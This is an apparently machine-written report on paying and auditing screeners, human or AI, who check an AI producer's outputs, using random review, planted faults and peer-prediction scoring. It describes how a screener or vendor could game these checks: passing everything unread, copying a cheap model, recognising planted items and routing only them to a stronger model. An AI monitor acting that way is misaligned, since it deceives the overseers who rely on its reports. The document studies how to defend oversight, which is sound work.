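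They also calculated contracts from benchmark data. For question answering, they used the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o as the provider's options. The coarse signal was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters, and the inspection was a comparison with an answer from GPT-4 Turbo. They assumed that a winning answer was worth $2. Under the best contract, the customer inspected only the short answers, paying $0.47 for those that won and $0.03 for long answers. This made GPT-4o the provider's best choice and gave the customer $1.00 per answer, 14% more than the best contract that didn't adapt inspections to the signal. It worked because GPT-4o tended to write shorter answers than GPT-4o mini. A provider could easily tell a cheap model to be brief, so a real contract could not rely on this signal for long.

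The coding example used six OpenAI models' success rates on 500 software problems from the SWE-Bench benchmark, the strongest model being GPT-5. The customer ran two tests and could pay for eight more. When tests were cheap, the best policy was to run the extra tests after two successes. At a higher price, it was to run them after two failures, and at a still higher price, it was never to run them. These results were calculated from old models' scores, and there was no provider that could respond to the contract.

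Saig and colleagues study a customer who inspects a provider's work. The larger difference is that in a screening pipeline, the screener chooses the coarse signal, which is the flag or pass. If reviewers checked passes with short notes less often, for example, the screener would learn to write short notes.

Fallah and Jordan (2023), in *Contract Design With Safety Inspections*, study a principal with a limited number of inspectors. Each agent chooses how much ordinary effort to make and whether to take a safety step that costs *k*. Skipping the step leads to visible harm with probability α. The principal inspects with probability β, and an inspection reveals whether the agent took the step. The agent loses its expected pay *P* if the harm occurs or an inspection catches it. For a given level of ordinary effort, it takes the step if

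*P*[1 − (1 − α)(1 − β)] ≥ *k*.

Suppose the step costs the agent *k* = $1,000 and skipping it causes harm with probability α = 1%. Without inspection, the pay at stake has to be $100,000. It falls to about $9,200 if the principal inspects 10% of the time, and to about $2,000 at 50%. Fallah and Jordan focus on contracts that give the agent a share of the value it creates, which limits how far pay can replace inspection. If that value is *R* and α is below *k*/*R*, no share is large enough without inspection. In the running example, screening is worth $72,300 a day to the designer and costs $1,000 in effort. By this formula, a screener on such a contract would skip the work unless doing so led to visible harm on at least 1.4% of days.

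When inspections become more expensive, the principal does best to inspect less and pay more. When the safety step becomes more expensive, pay rises again, but the best inspection rate can go up or down because higher pay partly substitutes for inspection. With several agents and too few inspectors, the principal has to decide whom to inspect, and Fallah and Jordan give an algorithm that finds a nearly optimal allocation. In their case study, where the agents differ only in how much they cost to inspect, the principal leaves many of the expensive ones uninspected and concentrates on the cheap ones. An agent can therefore gain by making itself hard to inspect. A designer with several screening vendors should expect the same behavior, such as a vendor leaving no notes to help the reviewer.

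Their inspections also reveal more than a review of a pass does. *Clause for Concern* (Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues), an earlier version of the adaptive-contracts paper, distinguishes inspecting an agent's action from inspecting its outcome. Inspecting the action would show whether the screener read the output. Reviewing a pass shows only whether the output is faulty, and 98% of outputs are sound even if nobody reads them. One reviewed pass therefore reveals very little about the screener, so the designer has to count misses over many reviews.

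### Estimating the misses

The reviewer judges all of the flagged outputs but only some of the passed ones, so the judged outputs are not a representative sample. At 5% review, a careful screener's judged outputs include 181 faults on an average day, 180 that it flagged and one that it missed. A designer who calculated rates from the judged outputs alone would conclude that 16% of outputs are faulty and that the screener catches 99.4% of faults, but the true figures are 2% and 90%.

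Agarwal and colleagues correct for this with inverse-probability weighting, which counts each judged output as many times as it takes to represent the similar outputs that nobody judged. If *g* is the value the designer assigns to each of the four cases, the estimated average value over *n* outputs is

(1/*n*) Σ *S*<sub>i</sub>*g*<sub>i</sub> / *w*<sub>i</sub>,

where *S*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the reviewer judged output *i* and 0 otherwise, and *w*<sub>i</sub> is the probability of that happening, which is 1 for a flag and ρ for a pass. The estimate is correct on average because the draw doesn't depend on whether the output is faulty.

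To estimate the number of misses, the designer divides the number exposed by ρ. At 5%, each exposed miss represents 20, so one exposed miss and 180 confirmed flags give an estimated 200 faults and a hit rate of 90%. The $118 miss charge works out to $5.88 for each of those 20 misses.

The weights make the estimate noisy. If there are *M* misses, each exposed with probability ρ, the variance of the estimate is *M*(1 − ρ)/ρ. For 20 misses a day at 5% review, the standard deviation is 19.5, about as large as the number of misses. At 1% review it is 44.5. Even at 5%, a single day's estimate for a careful screener will usually be 0, 20 or 40, which makes it almost useless. The relative error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of exposed misses, so an error of 10% requires about 100 of them. At 5% review, about one miss is exposed per day, so this takes more than three months.

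Reviewing suspicious passes more often helps a little. In the previous section's example, 800 of the passes looked slightly odd and contained 12 of the 20 misses. If the designer could identify the odd passes without relying on the screener, the best use of the same 467 reviews would be to sample about 16% of the odd passes and 4% of the others. The standard deviation would fall from 19.5 to about 16. To keep the screener's incentives the same, the designer would have to penalize an exposed miss about four times as heavily in the group it samples less, because a miss there is about a quarter as likely to be reviewed.

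The estimate also depends on the reviewer's judgments, and even a small error rate can make it far too high. Suppose a reviewer confirms 90% of real faults and wrongly finds a fault in 5% of sound outputs. Checking 5% of passed outputs, it would report about 24 misses a day for a careful screener, 23 of them false, and about 33 for a screener that passed everything. The designer would then estimate that the careful screener missed 484 faults a day, when it actually missed 20.

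If the error rates are known, the designer can subtract the expected number of false reports, but random variation remains. The daily gap between the two screeners would be less than twice the typical daily variation, although a week's figures would separate them clearly. Someone should therefore check each apparent miss again before it is recorded or counted against the screener. At 24 apparent misses a day, this costs about $240 and would leave about one false report if the errors in the two checks were independent. Running the same model again may repeat the mistake.

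### Detecting a careless screener

With an accurate reviewer and 5% review, a careful screener has about one exposed miss a day and a screener that passes everything has about ten. The daily number approximately follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events. Investigating whenever there are five or more exposed misses in a day would catch the screener that passes everything on 97% of days and raise a false alarm about a careful one on 0.4% of days, or about once in nine months.

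At 1% review, one day isn't enough to reliably tell a careless screener from a careful one. An alarm set at two exposed misses would catch the careless screener 59% of the time and falsely flag the careful one on nearly 2% of days. Over a week, the careless screener would have an expected 14 exposed misses and the careful one 1.4. An alarm set at six would then catch more than 99% of careless screeners and falsely flag about 0.3% of careful ones. The designer can thus save money on reviews by waiting longer, but a screener that passes everything costs about $170,000 a day more than a careful one.

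Random review can also distinguish the two earlier screeners whose flag logs looked almost identical, the half-careful one and the careful one with a better producer. The half-careful screener missed about 105 faults a day and the careful one about 11, so reviewing 5% of what each passed would expose about 5.3 and 0.5 misses a day. An alarm set to go off at three or more exposed misses in a day would go off on nearly 90% of days for the half-careful screener and on fewer than 2% for the careful one.

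Smaller lapses take longer to detect. A screener that reads 80% of outputs and passes the rest unread misses 56 faults a day, of which the review exposes 2.8 on average. The alarm at five would go off on only 15% of days. Over ten days, this screener would average 28 exposed misses, compared with 10 for one that reads everything. An alarm at 19 would catch 97% of such screeners with a false-alarm rate below 1%, but by then the unread outputs would have cost the designer well over $300,000. Charging for each exposed miss works better against lapses of this size because it doesn't require proof. The screener saves $200 a day in effort and $12 in charges for overturned flags, but pays an extra $212 on average for exposed misses. It only breaks even, so any margin in the payments makes the lapse unprofitable from the start.

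The designer should also compare exposed misses with confirmed flags instead of looking at the misses alone. If the producer produced three times as many faults, a careful screener would have three exposed misses a day, slightly more than the screener that reads 80% has at the original fault rate. But the careful screener would also have 540 confirmed flags, so its estimated hit rate would still be 90%. The screener that reads 80% has 144 confirmed flags and an estimated hit rate of 72%.

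A careful screener can still have a low hit rate, because the producer's faults may have become harder to see. To check for this, the designer can take the faulty outputs that the screener is known to have passed, mix them with enough ordinary outputs to disguise them, and give them all to another screener known to be careful. If the second screener flags most of the faulty outputs, the first probably didn't read them. This works only if careful screeners tend to miss the same faults. If their misses are mostly random, the second screener would catch most of the faults even when the first had read carefully. Planted items are a more direct test, because the designer knows their difficulty in advance.

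## Keeping a screener careful when faults are rare

Suppose the producer in the running example improves until only 0.1% of its outputs are faulty, or 10 a day instead of 200. (We assume the fault rate doesn't depend on the screener, although a producer in training might make more faults if the screener is lax.) With no checks, these faults would do $10,000 of damage a day. A careful screener would catch nine of the ten and flag about 500 sound outputs. Its effort, the reviews and the missed fault would together cost $7,085 a day. Careful screening would therefore save about $2,900 a day, and it stays worthwhile down to about seven faults a day. But the screener now has to read 10,000 outputs to find nine faults, and some ways of rewarding it fail to keep it careful long before screening stops being worthwhile.

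### Why pay for accuracy fails

A payment for each correct decision is the first incentive to fail as faults become rarer. At the original 2% base rate, passing everything is 98% accurate and careful screening is 94.9% accurate, so no such payment can make care worthwhile. Careful screening is more accurate only if more than 5.3% of outputs are faulty, because below that rate false flags outnumber catches. If the producer improves enough to bring the fault rate below 5.3%, an unchanged accuracy bonus starts to reward carelessness.

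If the careful screener never flagged a sound output, it would be right on 99.8% of outputs, 1.8 percentage points more than a screener that passes everything. To cover $0.10 of effort, the designer would have to pay 0.10 / 0.018, or $5.56, per correct decision. If 0.1% of outputs were faulty, the advantage would be 0.09 points and the payment would be $111. The designer would owe this amount on almost every output, because almost every decision would be correct.

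| Base rate | Pay per correct decision, no false flags | Daily cost of that pay | Bonus per confirmed catch, 5% false flags | Daily cost of bonuses minus charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $5.56 | $55,400 | $5.88 | $1,000 |
| 0.5% | $22.22 | $222,100 | $23.53 | $1,000 |
| 0.1% | $111.11 | $1,111,000 | $117.65 | $1,000 |

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this problem the human–AI contracting paradox. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, they argue that the pay needed for consistent oversight rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, even where a person and an AI together would produce the best outcome. A rational firm may then limit its use of advanced AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon explains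 that workers put in less effort because they think a careful review is unlikely to find an error.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, by Yin, Su and Li, generalises the result. In their model, a person completes tasks with an AI assistant that is wrong with probability *p*. The person chooses an effort *e* at a cost *c*(*e*) and corrects a wrong answer with probability *q*(*e*), but never spoils a right one. The final answer is therefore correct with probability

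1 − *p*(1 − *q*(*e*)).

Here the screener never raises false flags. Each extra unit of effort costs at least as much as the last and helps no more than the last. Payments can't be negative.

Their first theorem covers risk-neutral workers whose pay rises linearly with the number of correct answers. To sustain any given level of effort, the expected payment must be at least a constant divided by *p*, because a little more effort raises the chance of a correct answer by only *p* times the improvement in *q*. Spot checks on randomly chosen tasks don't avoid this, because the AI is usually right on those tasks too. The second theorem allows any payment that never falls when another answer is correct, including bonuses for reaching a target and pay for agreeing with other workers. For a risk-neutral worker, the expected payment must still grow at least as fast as log(1/*p*).

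The second theorem is less discouraging than it sounds, because its proof requires a single payment rule to sustain effort at every error rate, whereas a designer who knows the current rate can choose a rule to suit it. At a base rate of 0.1%, a screener that raises no false flags averages one wrong decision a day if it is careful and ten if it passes everything. If the designer pays $1,100 for each day with no more than two wrong decisions, and faults occur independently, a careful screener earns the payment on 92% of days and one that passes everything earns it on 0.3%. This costs about $1,010 a day, compared with $1.1 million for paying per decision. If the base rate halved, passing everything would become the more profitable strategy, and the designer would have to allow fewer mistakes or base each payment on a longer period.

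Deductions also help. The designer could pay $0.11 for each correct decision and charge $111 for each wrong one, which again costs $1,000 a day. But both schemes require someone to discover every miss, and most passes in a screening pipeline go unreviewed.

### Large bonuses for rare catches

Paying for confirmed catches avoids the sharp rise in cost because the designer pays only when there is a fault to catch. In the table, the bonus is 20 times as large at the lowest base rate, but the screener earns it a twentieth as often. The charge for an overturned flag stays at about $0.12.

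But the size of the single payment causes its own problems. A designer who can't pay more than $50 for a catch can't motivate careful work at all. The careful screener's daily pay also depends more on luck, and now typically varies by about $350, compared with $78 before. A person who reads 100 outputs a day would wait 11 working days on average for a $118 bonus and would receive none in about 15% of months.

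The bonus also has to match the screener's estimate of how often the producer's outputs are faulty. A screener that estimates the rate at only 0.05% will value the $118 bonus at half of what the designer intended. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies this kind of error, in which workers misjudge an AI's capability and base their effort on the mistaken estimate.

The worst problem arises when the reviewer sometimes confirms false flags. If it confirms 90% of real faults and 5% of sound outputs, as assumed earlier, the charge has to be about $7.05 instead of $0.12, and the bonus about $131. If the designer settles each item separately and can't pay less than zero, the screener has to earn $7.05 for every item it passes. The rent is then about $70,000 a day, seven times the damage the faults would do with no screening.

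A designer can reduce these problems if the producer's faults are concentrated in outputs that are easy to identify. The Wharton summary likewise recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Suppose all ten faults occur in 1,000 outputs that involve database changes. The screener can then ignore the other 9,000. The base rate among the 1,000 is 1%, so the bonus falls to $11.76 and the cost of effort falls to $100 a day.

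Bonuses that vary from task to task may be hard for people to follow. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports an experiment in which bonuses that depended on the AI's confidence improved the joint performance of people and AI, but also increased mental load and reduced the share of tasks that people completed.

### Planting faults

The designer can also show the screener more faults without the producer making more. Suppose the designer secretly adds 190 outputs with known faults to the day's 10,000. The screener then sees 200 faults in 10,190 outputs, or 1.96%, and the bonus falls from $118 to $5.99. Reading the planted outputs costs the screener $19 in effort. The designer gets the incentives of the old producer and the low damage of the new one, and so doesn't need to prefer a less reliable AI.

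Far fewer plants are enough if the only aim is to keep the bonus below a cap. A $50 cap requires about 14 a day. Adding more plants makes the screener's pay depend less on luck, but their total cost must stay below what screening saves. Each plant must therefore cost less than about $15 to make if there are 190 a day, or less than about $200 if there are 14.

Rahman's *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012) gives the theoretical argument for such tests. In its introductory example, a restaurant owner, Ann, hires Bob to compare each night's takings with the bills. If she pays him extra for finding a mismatch, he can report one without counting, and if she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to count. So Ann sometimes secretly removes money from the till. On those nights Bob gets his wage only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none, so he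 has to count to know which report will earn it.

In Rahman's formal version, a monitor can observe a worker at a cost of 1. The principal secretly tells the worker to work with probability μ and to shirk otherwise. The monitor receives 1/μ for correctly reporting work and 1/(1 − μ) for correctly reporting shirking. A monitor who reports without observing earns 1 on average, whichever answer they give. A monitor who observes is always correct and earns 2 on average, and the extra 1 exactly covers the cost of observing. The bonus and charge in the running example have the same structure. For a screener that never errs and whose effort costs $1, the bonus is 1/π and the charge is 1/(1 − π).

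Rahman also shows why some faults have to exist. If the worker always worked, the monitor could report "work" without looking, and the worker would then have no reason to work. Shirking arranged as a test can be very rare, but the payment for detecting it grows without limit as it becomes rarer. He lists many real tests of this kind. American airport security inspectors face covert tests, police departments have left wallets of marked money near patrol officers, and requesters on Amazon's Mechanical Turk mix in images whose quality they already know.

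His contract is vulnerable to collusion because the worker could tell the monitor about the secret instruction. A designer who asked the producer to make deliberate faults would run the same risk. Altering finished outputs is safer because the producer then has no secret to share.

Yin and colleagues propose the same remedy for their own problem. With probability ρ, the AI assistant deliberately shows a wrong answer, and the worker earns a bonus *b* for correcting it. The reward for effort then depends on ρ instead of *p*. In their simplest case, *q*(*e*) = *e* and *c*(*e*) = *e*²/2, so a risk-neutral worker chooses effort ρ*b*. If the designer wants an effort of 0.8 from a worker whose assistant is wrong 1% of the time, paying for accuracy requires a reward of 80 for each correct answer. With deliberate errors in 5% of tasks, a bonus of 16 is enough, and the average payment falls from about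 80 per task to 0.64.

Their worker has to supply the right answer to earn the bonus, but a screener only has to press "flag", so the designer still needs the $0.12 charge for overturned flags.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on survey data about American voters and on protein data, using simulated workers rather than people. To reach a given statistical precision, the method needed roughly 80% less money than the alternatives on the voter data and 70% less on the protein data. The simulated workers responded to pay as the model assumes, except in one variant where they made only a quarter to three quarters of the predicted effort. The method still did better than the alternatives in that variant. These results show how much the mechanism could save if people behaved like the simulated workers.

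Planted items also solve most of the problems caused by an unreliable reviewer. The designer knows the correct answer for each planted item, so they can pay bonuses only on those items, at $6.31 each, and ignore false confirmations. The charge is then about $0.13 instead of $7.05.

Planted faults also measure carefulness much faster than random review does. At a base rate of 0.1%, reviewing 5% of passes would expose a miss about once in 20 days if the screener is careful, and about once in two days if it passes everything. With 190 planted faults a day, one day is enough to distinguish a careful screener, which flags about 171 of them, give or take four, from one that reads only 80% of outputs, which flags about 137.

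### What makes a planted item useful

This assumes that the screener can't recognise a plant without doing the work. If it could, it would collect about $1,140 a day for flagging the 190 plants and passing everything else unread, and the designer would see a perfect hit rate. If it could recognise half of them, the other half would have to supply the incentive, and the bonus would rise to $11.31. Yin and colleagues find that a worker's effort on an ordinary task depends on how likely the worker thinks it is to be a test. If workers put that chance at 80% of the true rate, in the simplest case they make 80% of the effort. The incentive disappears only when they are certain that a task isn't a test.

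Yin and colleagues suggest two ways to make plants. The designer can alter a sound output, which is easy to do in bulk but may leave recognisable traces, or reuse genuine past faults, which look natural but are scarce. At nine confirmed catches a day, it takes three weeks to collect the 190 plants needed for one day. Past catches are also biased towards faults that the screener finds easy, so a high hit rate on them is weak evidence that it would find the others. Misses found through random review or complaints make better tests, but they also go out of date, because a better producer may make different faults from its predecessor.

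The planted faults also have to include every kind of fault that takes separate work to find. Suppose half of the ten real faults are security flaws, looking for them takes half of the screener's effort, and all the planted faults are logic errors. Catching security flaws would then earn the screener about $27 a day in bonuses and cost it $500 in effort. It would do better to skip that part of the check, and its hit rate on the planted faults would stay the same.

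Finally, the pipeline must remove every planted fault before release. A careful screener passes about 19 of the 190, and if the pipeline missed one in twenty of those, almost one extra fault a day would reach users, nearly doubling the number released. The designer should keep the list of plants where the screener can't read it and have the release system check every output against it. It also makes sense to remove most flagged plants before they reach the reviewer, since reviewing all 171 would cost $1,710 a day. A few can go through to test the reviewer.

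Even with plants, the designer still has to set the bonus and charge so that the screener flags at the right threshold. The designer wants to review outputs that have more than a 1% chance of containing a real fault. Since there are 19 plants for every real fault, the screener should give an output at that threshold about a 17% chance of being faulty, planted or real. The bonus therefore has to be about five times the charge. If the hit and false-flag rates stay the same, a bonus of $12.88 and a charge of $2.60 would achieve this and still motivate careful work. Without plants, the bonus would have to be about $253. The larger charge makes it too expensive to settle item by item without negative payments, so payments have to be settled by the day or longer.

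### Evidence from human screening

Psychologists have studied rare faults mainly through visual search, in which people look for a target among similar objects. They call the tendency to miss rare targets the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that making targets rarer can raise the miss rate from 10% to 30–40% with no other change to the task. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport officers also show the effect, and their targets can be very rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America.

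Caruso and colleagues describe the effect as mainly a change in how much evidence people require before reporting a target, and much less a loss of ability to tell targets from other objects. False alarms usually fall as misses rise. Someone trying to be right as often as possible should become more reluctant to report a target as targets become rarer, so part of the effect resembles the response to being paid for accuracy. But *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* also describes findings that people inspect fewer objects when targets are rare and decide sooner that there is no target. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

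Rewards help somewhat. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when they were equal. When reward and frequency favoured different targets, frequency had the stronger effect. A bonus calculated for a rational screener may therefore be too small for a human one.

Many other remedies have failed, including making people wait before answering and showing them live which parts of the image they had not yet looked at. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies and only one improved detection. That remedy, short bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback, also increased false alarms.

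*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested planted items more directly. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among shapes resembling an L. Each student did one block of 250 ordinary trials, 10% of which contained a T, and another block with 50 extra trials added. For half of the students, the extra trials all contained a T and were scattered through the block. For the others, the extra trials came together in the middle of the block, and half of them contained a T. Students received feedback only on the extra trials. Both versions improved detection on the ordinary trials, while false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Students also took longer to decide that there was no T, averaging 2.99 seconds instead of 2.76.

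A second experiment had two possible targets, a T and an O. The benefit for each depended on how often it appeared in the extra trials, so practice on one did little for the other. In a third experiment, eye tracking showed that the extra trials drew people's gaze towards objects resembling the frequent target, but didn't make them inspect more objects. A fourth suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, and not from feedback alone. These findings support planting every important kind of fault, but give less reason to think that planted faults make the search more thorough in general.

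For years, airports have used threat image projection, which inserts pictures of weapons or explosives into X-ray images of real luggage and tells the officer afterward that the image was a test. Becker and colleagues note that many countries require it, and that officers whose monthly detection rate falls below a set standard must take further training. Its main uses have been training and measurement. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* adds that it makes targets more frequent and gives officers feedback they would otherwise rarely get. Its wide use shows that planted items are practical on a large scale, but doesn't show how many real threats they help officers find. The study of breast screening found that inserting test cases gave no better sensitivity than having two people screen each image.

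Caruso and colleagues review experiments in which telling people the right answer after every trial strengthened the low-prevalence effect, apparently by teaching them how rare targets were. In some tasks the effect disappeared without feedback. Telling a human screener about every random review that confirmed a pass may likewise teach them that faults are rare. Reporting only the results for planted faults and confirmed misses avoids this.

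### What carries over to models

These experiments involved people, and some of the results have no clear counterpart in a model. A model with frozen weights that reads each output in a fresh context can't become bored or be influenced by a long run of sound outputs. Its chance of catching a particular fault is therefore the same whether such faults are common or rare. If it reads many outputs in one long context, the earlier ones could affect its decisions, and the designer would have to test for that.

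The change in how much evidence a screener requires is more likely to carry over to models, but through training, because rewarding accuracy when faults are rare favours passing everything. Adding planted faults to the training examples weakens that incentive. The lesson about matching planted faults to real ones probably applies too, since a model trained on one kind of planted fault may learn the signs of that kind, or traces left by whoever made the plants.

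Once a model's weights are frozen, planted items can no longer make it more careful, but they still measure its hit rate. If the screener is run by a vendor, planted items can also motivate the vendor, because it can cut its computing costs at any time and a bonus for catching them gives it a reason not to. Planted items should arrive through the same channel as ordinary outputs, with the same formatting and timing, so that the vendor can't pick them out and send only those to its better model.

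## Comparing screeners with one another when review is unavailable

All the payments described so far need a verdict on at least some outputs, either from a reviewer or from a designer who planted a fault. Some pipelines can't supply enough verdicts, because experts may have time for only a handful of outputs a week or the truth may emerge too late. The economist Yaron Azrieli notes that pay can't depend on the true state of the world if nobody will observe it until the far future. The designer can instead give some outputs to two screeners, who decide separately, and pay each one according to how its answers relate to the other's.

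### Agreement beyond chance

A simple bonus for matching answers would reward carelessness. Two screeners that pass everything always agree, while two careful ones in the running example agree on only 90.3% of outputs if their errors are independent, because each makes some mistakes. Even with a careful partner, a screener would earn more by passing everything, since it would then agree with its partner on 93.3% of outputs.

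Peer prediction solves this by rewarding only the agreement that chance would not produce. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, trace the idea to a 2005 paper by Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser and describe a later version called correlated agreement. For yes-or-no answers, a screener gains *K* if it and its partner give the same answer on an output they both judged. It also loses *K* if its answer on that output matches its partner's answer on a different one. The second comparison shows how often their answers would match even if they were judging different outputs.

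The table shows average results for two careful screeners that both judge 10,000 outputs. The numbers in brackets are the results expected by chance if each screener flagged 670 outputs independently of the other.

| | Second flags | Second passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flags | 186.5 (44.9) | 483.5 (625.1) | 670 |
| First passes | 483.5 (625.1) | 8,846.5 (8,704.9) | 9,330 |

The screeners agree on 9,033 outputs, about 283 more than chance would give. In general, the excess as a share of outputs is

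2π(1 − π)(*h*₁ − *a*₁)(*h*₂ − *a*₂),

where the subscripts refer to the two screeners. A screener that makes no effort flags faulty and sound outputs at the same rate, so its excess is zero whether it passes everything, flags everything or flags at random. For a careful pair the excess is 2.83%, so *K* must be at least 0.10 / 0.0283, or $3.53, to cover the effort of reading.

Because the formula multiplies the two screeners' levels of care, reading pays only if the partner reads too. If the partner reads 80% of the outputs and passes the rest, a careful screener earns $0.08 for $0.10 of effort. Each screener may then stop reading because it expects the other to stop. Setting *K* above the minimum gives some protection against this, and planting a few items gives more, because the reward for catching them doesn't depend on the partner.

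The score also doesn't produce the routing the designer wants. A screener gains by flagging an output whenever its partner is more likely than usual to flag it. If the partner's answer depends only on whether the output is faulty, the screener gains by flagging when the chance of a fault is above the 2% base rate. The smallest bonus and charge produced the same threshold, but the designer wants 1%.

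False flags can spread for the same reason. Suppose an output looks alarming at first glance but a careful reading shows it is sound. If the screener expects its partner to flag the output half the time, flagging it is worth about $3 more than passing it. Likewise, a screener that finds a subtle fault does better to pass the output if it expects its partner to miss the fault.

### When screeners share a cheap signal

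Correlated agreement rewards any signal the screeners share, even one unrelated to faults. The next table applies the $3.53 stake to several pairs of screeners. The weak model, from the discussion of vendors, costs $0.02 an item and flags 70% of faulty outputs and 10% of sound ones. We assume it gives both screeners identical answers.

| Pair | Agreement | By chance | Average pay per output |
|---|---|---|---|
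| Both careful, independent errors | 90.3% | 87.5% | $0.10 |
| Both pass everything | 100% | 100% | $0 |
| Both copy the weak model | 100% | 80.1% | $0.70 |
| Both flag outputs with an even number of characters | 100% | 50% | $1.77 |

Copying the weak model pays screeners seven times as much as careful work, and following the meaningless rule about characters pays even more. Screeners would have to coordinate to use that rule, but two people who paste outputs into the same chatbot share a signal without arranging it.

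Zhang and colleagues address this problem in crowdsourcing, where workers may submit answers from a large language model (LLM) as their own. The requester has an LLM label the same questions, groups the questions by the LLM's answer, and calculates the correlated-agreement score within each group. Workers who copied that LLM give much the same answer throughout a group, so they agree about as often on different questions as on the same one and score close to zero. Workers who read the questions still agree on details that the LLM's label doesn't capture.

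In the running example, the designer could run the weak model on all 10,000 outputs for $200 a day, then compare screeners separately on the outputs it flagged and the outputs it passed. Screeners that copied the weak model would earn nothing. If a careful screener's errors are independent of the weak model's, the necessary stake rises only from $3.53 to $3.80.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two sets of human labels. In the first, Mechanical Turk workers had judged whether 3,459 social-media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic, with five workers per comment. The second had 10,461 comparisons of two LLM answers, each labelled by two ordinary workers and two experts. The researchers replaced some workers with simulated cheats that copied an LLM, answered at random or usually gave the most common answer. They measured success by the probability that the method would score a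 genuine worker above a cheat, which would be 0.5 if the method were guessing.

When the copied model was GPT-4, the conditioned score reached 0.85 on the comparisons of LLM answers, while ordinary correlated agreement reached 0.70 and plain agreement 0.65. On the three kinds of comment label, the conditioned score reached 0.85 to 0.94, only 0.01 to 0.02 better than ordinary correlated agreement. Its advantage was larger in unfavourable mixtures of cheats. In the worst tenth of trials on the answer comparisons, it scored 0.77 or less, while the ordinary version scored 0.43 or less, which is worse than guessing. When the requester labelled only half of the questions, the conditioned score still beat the ordinary version in all but one combination of dataset and copied model.

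The method works best when the requester uses the same model as the cheats. If the requester doesn't know which model that is, Zhang and colleagues suggest taking the lowest score across the candidates. Even two runs of the same model remained correlated after the researchers conditioned on a third, so the method offers no general protection against a worker who reads the question and then blends in the model's answer. The simulations didn't test this strategy, and the cheats in them copied models that are now old.

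The method needs more care when the screeners are models. If two vendors honestly run the same strong model, their shared errors raise their score as much as their shared successes do. Conditioning on that model would remove the credit for shared errors, but also nearly all the reward for running the model. The designer should instead condition on the cheap substitute they want to discourage, and use screeners built on different models where possible.

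### Overlapping assignments

Duplicating every output doubles the cost of screening, so the designer needs to know how few duplicates are enough. Bohren and Kravitz (2013), in *Incentives for Spot Market Labor When Output is Unverifiable*, study a firm that hires online workers to answer yes-or-no questions and can't check the answers itself. A worker who makes the effort always learns the truth. The firm gives each worker a batch of *J* questions, gives each question to a second worker with probability *q*, and pays for the whole batch unless an answer conflicts with a co-worker's. If the commoner answer is right with probability *P*, the lowest wage per question that makes effort worthwhile is

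*c* / (1 − [(1 − *q* + 2*qP*) / (1 + *q*)]<sup>*J*</sup>).

The term in square brackets is the chance that a worker who guesses the more common answer avoids a conflict on one question. That worker is unlikely to avoid a conflict on every question in a large batch. When *P* is 98% and effort costs $0.10, one-question batches require two workers at $5 each, which costs as much as a review. In batches of 100, the cheapest plan duplicates about 48% of the questions and costs $0.20 per question. In batches of 1,000, it duplicates about 10% and costs $0.11 per question, only slightly more than the effort itself.

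These savings depend on workers who don't make mistakes. Two careful screeners disagree on 9.7% of outputs, while a screener that passes everything disagrees with a careful one on only 6.7%, so paying for batches without conflicts would favour the screener that passes everything. Bohren and Kravitz extend their result to workers who make errors, but only if those workers are right more often than someone who always gives the more common answer. In the running example, passing everything is right more often than careful screening, so the extension doesn't apply. The designer can still use large batches, but should pay for excess agreement across the batch rather than for having no conflicts.

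In a later version of the work, *Optimal Contracting with Costly State Verification, with an Application to Crowdsourcing*, Bohren and Kravitz (2016) pay workers more for matching on the rarer answer. In their example, 5% of images break a website's rules, and looking at an image costs a worker $0.02. If the site gives every image to two workers, it pays each $0.40 when both object and about $0.02 when both approve. A worker who looks earns $0.04 per image on average if the other worker does too. But two workers who object to everything would each earn $0.40 per image, whereas correlated agreement would pay them nothing.

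The 2016 paper also shows that a firm saves money if it can prove which answers it compared. If the firm can credibly promise to reveal a second worker's answers, it can pay only for batches that it checked in full, and batches of ten cost about $0.02 per image. If it can hide those answers to avoid paying, workers won't accept such a contract, and the cost rises to about $0.10 per image. A designer can get closer to the lower figure by showing both screeners the paired answers once the batch is closed.

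Bohren and Kravitz argue that giving workers some of the same questions is better than planting questions with known answers. If two workers each answer 100 questions and 10 of each worker's questions are plants, the firm gets 180 new answers. If they share 10 ordinary questions instead, it gets 190 for the same wages. But this comparison assumes that a plant and a shared question are equally good at exposing a worker who doesn't look. When faults are rare, planted faults are far more likely to expose one. A screener that passes everything would miss all ten planted faults, but if 2% of outputs are faulty, ten ordinary outputs have only an 18% chance of including any fault.

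### Checking a screener against itself

The second opinion can also come from the same person. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, study people who say which of two LLM answers they prefer, a task in which honest annotators often disagree. They compare checks by an expert with self-consistency checks, in which the annotator unknowingly judges some pairs twice. In their model, an annotator takes care over a share η of the pairs and tosses a coin on the rest. The chance that an annotator's answer passes a check is

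(1 + *k*η) / 2,

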